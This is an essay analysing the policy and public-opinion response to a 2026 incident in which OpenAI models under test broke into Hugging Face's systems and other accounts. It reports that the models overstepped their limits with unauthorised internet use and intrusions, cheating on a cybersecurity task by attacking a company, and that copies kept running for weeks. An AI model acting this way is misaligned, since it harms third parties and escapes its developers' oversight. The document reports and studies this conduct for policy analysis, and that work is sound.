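Models that OpenAI was testing compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They also got into accounts on several other services.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) dates the intrusion into Hugging Face to 10–13 July. According to a letter published by the Office of Representative Casar (2026), Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said it suspected an autonomous AI agent; OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agent was its own and disclosed the other accounts a week later.

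### The political response

Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's statement. The FRONTIER Act reused provisions drafted before the breach, so the incident probably affected its timing more than its content, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

On 30 July, Branch (2026) complained on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, that the incident had not yet prompted significant oversight. The next day, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). On 10 August, Casar and 28 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and called for hearings and a full investigation.

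News coverage continued because new facts kept appearing. An investigation can give reporters new stories for weeks, unlike a forecast. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that agents using an OpenAI model had taken two unauthorised actions during its own tests. OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports later that month. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website.

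The Senate inquiry began on 8 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, cited findings in OpenAI's report and called the company's conduct "reckless". CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* reports that he also cited Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague of Coxon's, then put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) links the rising concern in Congress to these warnings. It is unclear whether Hawley would have acted on the breach alone.

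Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI the following day. In his letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), he argues that the incident shows the need for compulsory independent audits, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. He had a remedy ready, the kind of preparation that both Elmore and Torges recommend.

By early November the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were also investigating, according to Nguyen and colleagues. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states seeking answers about the breach. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) had reported in June, before the breach, that a group of states was already investigating the company on a wide range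 of topics.

Protests grew little, if at all. Campaigners marched in San Francisco in September and in London in November, but the London march was not clearly larger than the one in February, five months before the incident. Both autumn marches also followed the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, so the breach was not the only possible reason to attend.

### What had become law

Congress had passed no law in response by 4 December. In late September President Trump announced that executives of six AI developers had accepted voluntary safety principles, which include working with independent auditors. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the agreement specifies no consequences for a company that breaks it.

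California and New York enacted AI laws that autumn, but they dealt with children and chatbots. Both states had passed their frontier AI laws in 2025, before the incident. Bereaved parents could testify about chatbots, whereas the victim of the July incident was a technology company that many voters had probably never heard of.

The investigations may matter even without a new law, because the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act without Congress, as the nuclear regulator did after Three Mile Island. But they can only enforce existing laws, none of which requires a company to show that a model is safe before testing it.

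The incident also changed OpenAI's behaviour to some extent. Axios reports that the company slowed the release of a model, and TechSpot reports that it promised stronger isolation, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring. Blumenthal was not reassured, pointing out that on 3 September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which the company described as "less monitorable".

### Rogue agent, corporate failure or ordinary lapse

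People who agreed on the basic facts still disagreed about what kind of event it was, and how it is classified affects who should respond.

Hawley, Blumenthal and Casar all described AI models or agents as "rogue" or "going rogue". This language helps campaigners who fear losing control of AI, because they have predicted for years that models would do harmful things nobody had asked for. It also supports remedies such as the off switch in the AI Kill Switch Act. Politicians of both parties can use it easily, because they can oppose rogue machines without taking a general view on regulating business.

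Nguyen and colleagues object that the same language helps OpenAI, because a company looks less responsible if its agent acted independently. They prefer to start with what managers and staff did. By their account, an OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet use on 26 May and did not shut the test down. Staff decided to let it continue after a security alert on 27 June, and resumed the work on 7 July, two days after another alert. OpenAI found the last active copy only on 29 July, which left 64 days in which people could have acted sooner.

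Nguyen and colleagues warn that if investigators start by asking why the model behaved as it did, they help the company present the breach as novel and unforeseeable. Hawley had asked Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Nguyen and colleagues think companies would like enforcers to treat this question as a mystery.

Branch had made a similar argument in July, stressing that OpenAI chose the conditions of the test and deliberately left some safeguards off. Treating the incident as a corporate failure helps consumer groups and state attorneys general, who know how to pursue a negligent company. That framing also leads to familiar remedies such as incident reporting, independent evaluation and enforceable standards.

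Nguyen and colleagues are persuasive about responsibility, but they go too far when they say a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions. OpenAI's staff set up the test and loosened the rules, but according to the company, the models were supposed to solve a cybersecurity problem and attacked Hugging Face to cheat. A company can be negligent with a system whose behaviour it cannot fully predict, and that unpredictability is a reason to take more care. The European Union's product liability directive takes roughly this position by holding developers liable for unexpected behaviour. Campaigners worried about loss of control can therefore blame the company without giving up their main concern.

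Some security specialists thought the incident was less remarkable than either version of events implies. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers thought the attack was noisy, relied on old techniques and should have been stopped. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said of some of the other accounts that "the front door was left open". On this view the remedy is better security, which helps people who oppose new AI laws. The same view is less favourable to OpenAI, because a company deserves more blame for failing to stop an attack when doing so would have been easy.

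The incident also gave people an argument for fewer restrictions. The House subcommittee's leaders noted that safeguards can prevent defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack. Constantin adds that some people saw the breach as an argument for open models, which anyone can download and run. Both sides used the event to promote what they already wanted, as happens after mass shootings.

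OpenAI accepted that the event was alarming but described it as a warning about AI "across the industry". That description is convenient for OpenAI because it implies that its competitors share the problem, but it may still be correct. An OpenAI employee quoted in Blumenthal's letter said that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company, and other developers may have had similar experiences.

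Some of the confusion Elmore had predicted did occur. The Pennsylvania attorney general's announcement says OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July, although the company was testing it internally and said it had never intended to release it. But most officials identified the right company and general problem within days. The outcome was much better than in Elmore's hospital example, probably because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and OpenAI admitted its part.

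### Opinion before and after

A poll taken after the incident can show its effect only if pollsters had asked the same question before. Two polling series nearly meet this condition.

YouGov asked Americans about the pace of AI between 29 May and 1 June (YouGov, 2026) and again on 25–27 July (YouGov, 2026), with what appear to be the same answer options. Reuters/Ipsos asked voters in October 2026 about the risk of AI getting out of control, and Reuters compares the result with a poll from August 2025.

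| Opinion | Before 21 July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 65%, May–June 2026 | 63%, July 2026 |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind (Reuters) | About the same as in 2026, August 2025 | 62%, October 2026 |
| The US government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |

Neither question about the general danger of AI shows a rise. The July YouGov poll has a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier poll was about as precise, the margin of error on the change is nearly 5 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3. That rules out a shift as large as the one after the Deepwater Horizon accident, when support for offshore drilling fell 9 points within about a month. However, YouGov began interviewing only four days after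 OpenAI's disclosure, when many people may not have heard about it.

The October poll allowed 11 weeks for the news to spread, but its baseline is more than a year old, so concern could have fallen before July and then recovered. The rise on military targets shows that these polls can detect changes in opinion, but the United States' war with Iran is a more likely cause of that rise than the breach, which involved no weapons.

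Small differences in wording can create a false trend here. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 67 per cent of respondents thought AI would have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. Comparing that with the 62 per cent from October 2026 does not show that fear declined, because the second question was about the future of humankind.

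The September Reuters/Ipsos poll, conducted online among 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September, has attracted the most attention. According to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, which carries the Reuters report, 39 per cent thought AI's effect on society was negative. The August figure was 36 per cent, and no earlier poll had found a larger share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March.

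That 3-point rise is poor evidence about the incident. Both polls came after 21 July, so comparing them can't show how opinion changed from before that date to after it. The rise is also no larger than the September poll's margin of error, which NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives as 3 points, and the margin on a difference between two such polls is about 4 points. Even a larger rise might only have continued an older trend. The share of people telling Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives had risen 11 points in the year to March 2026, or about one point a month. At that rate, it would have risen another 6 points by September without the incident.

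In the poll's most striking results, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing. There are no earlier figures to compare these with. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a later poll in which 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. If people learned anything from the breach, it may have been more about hacking than about catastrophe, but these figures alone can't show that they did.

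Polls by other organisations also suggest that opinion on the pace of AI barely changed. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent held this view in February, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 64 per cent in an AP-NORC poll published in October.

The average held steady, but the gap between the parties may have grown. In YouGov's two polls, the share of Republicans who thought AI was advancing too quickly fell from 66 to 56 per cent, while Democrats went from 71 to 68 and independents rose from 59 to 65. In the October AP-NORC poll, the share was about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Figures for a single party are less reliable than those for the whole sample, and AP-NORC's methods differ from YouGov's. Still, the advocacy coalition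 framework would predict such a split. Trump's description of AI takeover warnings as a "hoax" in September may have widened the gap, but it came too late to affect the July figures.

### Other explanations

Several other developments could have changed opinion during the same months:

- Jobs: six weeks before the disclosure, 53 per cent of Americans already feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). A CBS News poll in September, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also found people concerned about AI taking jobs.
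- Data centres: in YouGov's May–June poll, 60 per cent opposed building them in their own communities, and the dispute continued through the summer.
- Other hacks: Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI that came to light afterwards.
- The election: candidates of both parties were campaigning on AI by October.
- Warnings from inside the industry: 69 per cent of people in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

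Most of these would tend to raise concern about AI, so any rise after July could not safely be attributed to the breach. They also make the lack of a rise more informative, because fear for the future of humankind stayed about where it had been in August 2025 despite the breach and all the other bad news. Either the breach had little effect on that fear, or something such as the president's reassurance or people's growing use of AI offset its effect.

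Another possibility is that the news did not reach enough people. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the breach. An experiment that described the incident to a random half of respondents could measure how much difference knowing about it makes, but not how many people the news had reached.

None of these questions measures salience. The breach may have led people who were already worried about AI to give the issue more weight when voting, without changing anyone's mind about whether AI is dangerous.

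### Which of Birkland's conditions the incident met

The incident meets Birkland's definition of a focusing event only in part, and less well the more one knows about it.

The incident was sudden for the public, but OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. It looked rare in July, when OpenAI called it "unprecedented", but later disclosures and the employee's remark about related incidents suggest it was an unusually serious case of a more common problem. Repeated incidents could strengthen the case for regulation, but if people get used to them, they could also have the effect that Elmore and Gwern feared.

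The public and policymakers seem to have learned of the breach at about the same time, which is another of Birkland's conditions. The House members relied on the companies' public statements and news reports, and in August they were still asking whether OpenAI had told any government agency. This made it harder for OpenAI to agree on an account of the breach with officials before its critics could respond.

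The incident did limited direct harm, but Birkland's definition also includes events that reveal the possibility of greater harm. The dispute over the incident's meaning is about whether it revealed such a possibility. Hawley tried to expand the issue by asking what would happen if AI agents broke into banks or utilities, while calling the breach an ordinary security lapse helps to contain the issue.

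Birkland also found that organised groups influence what follows an event, and campaigners were better placed to do so in 2026 than in 2023. Public Citizen had specific demands within nine days, and several legislators had bills. The obstacles were political. In October, 61 per cent of Republican voters and 80 per cent of Democrats told Reuters/Ipsos they supported stricter AI regulation, but the president opposed slowing AI development, and by September the Republican-led House was in recess until November.
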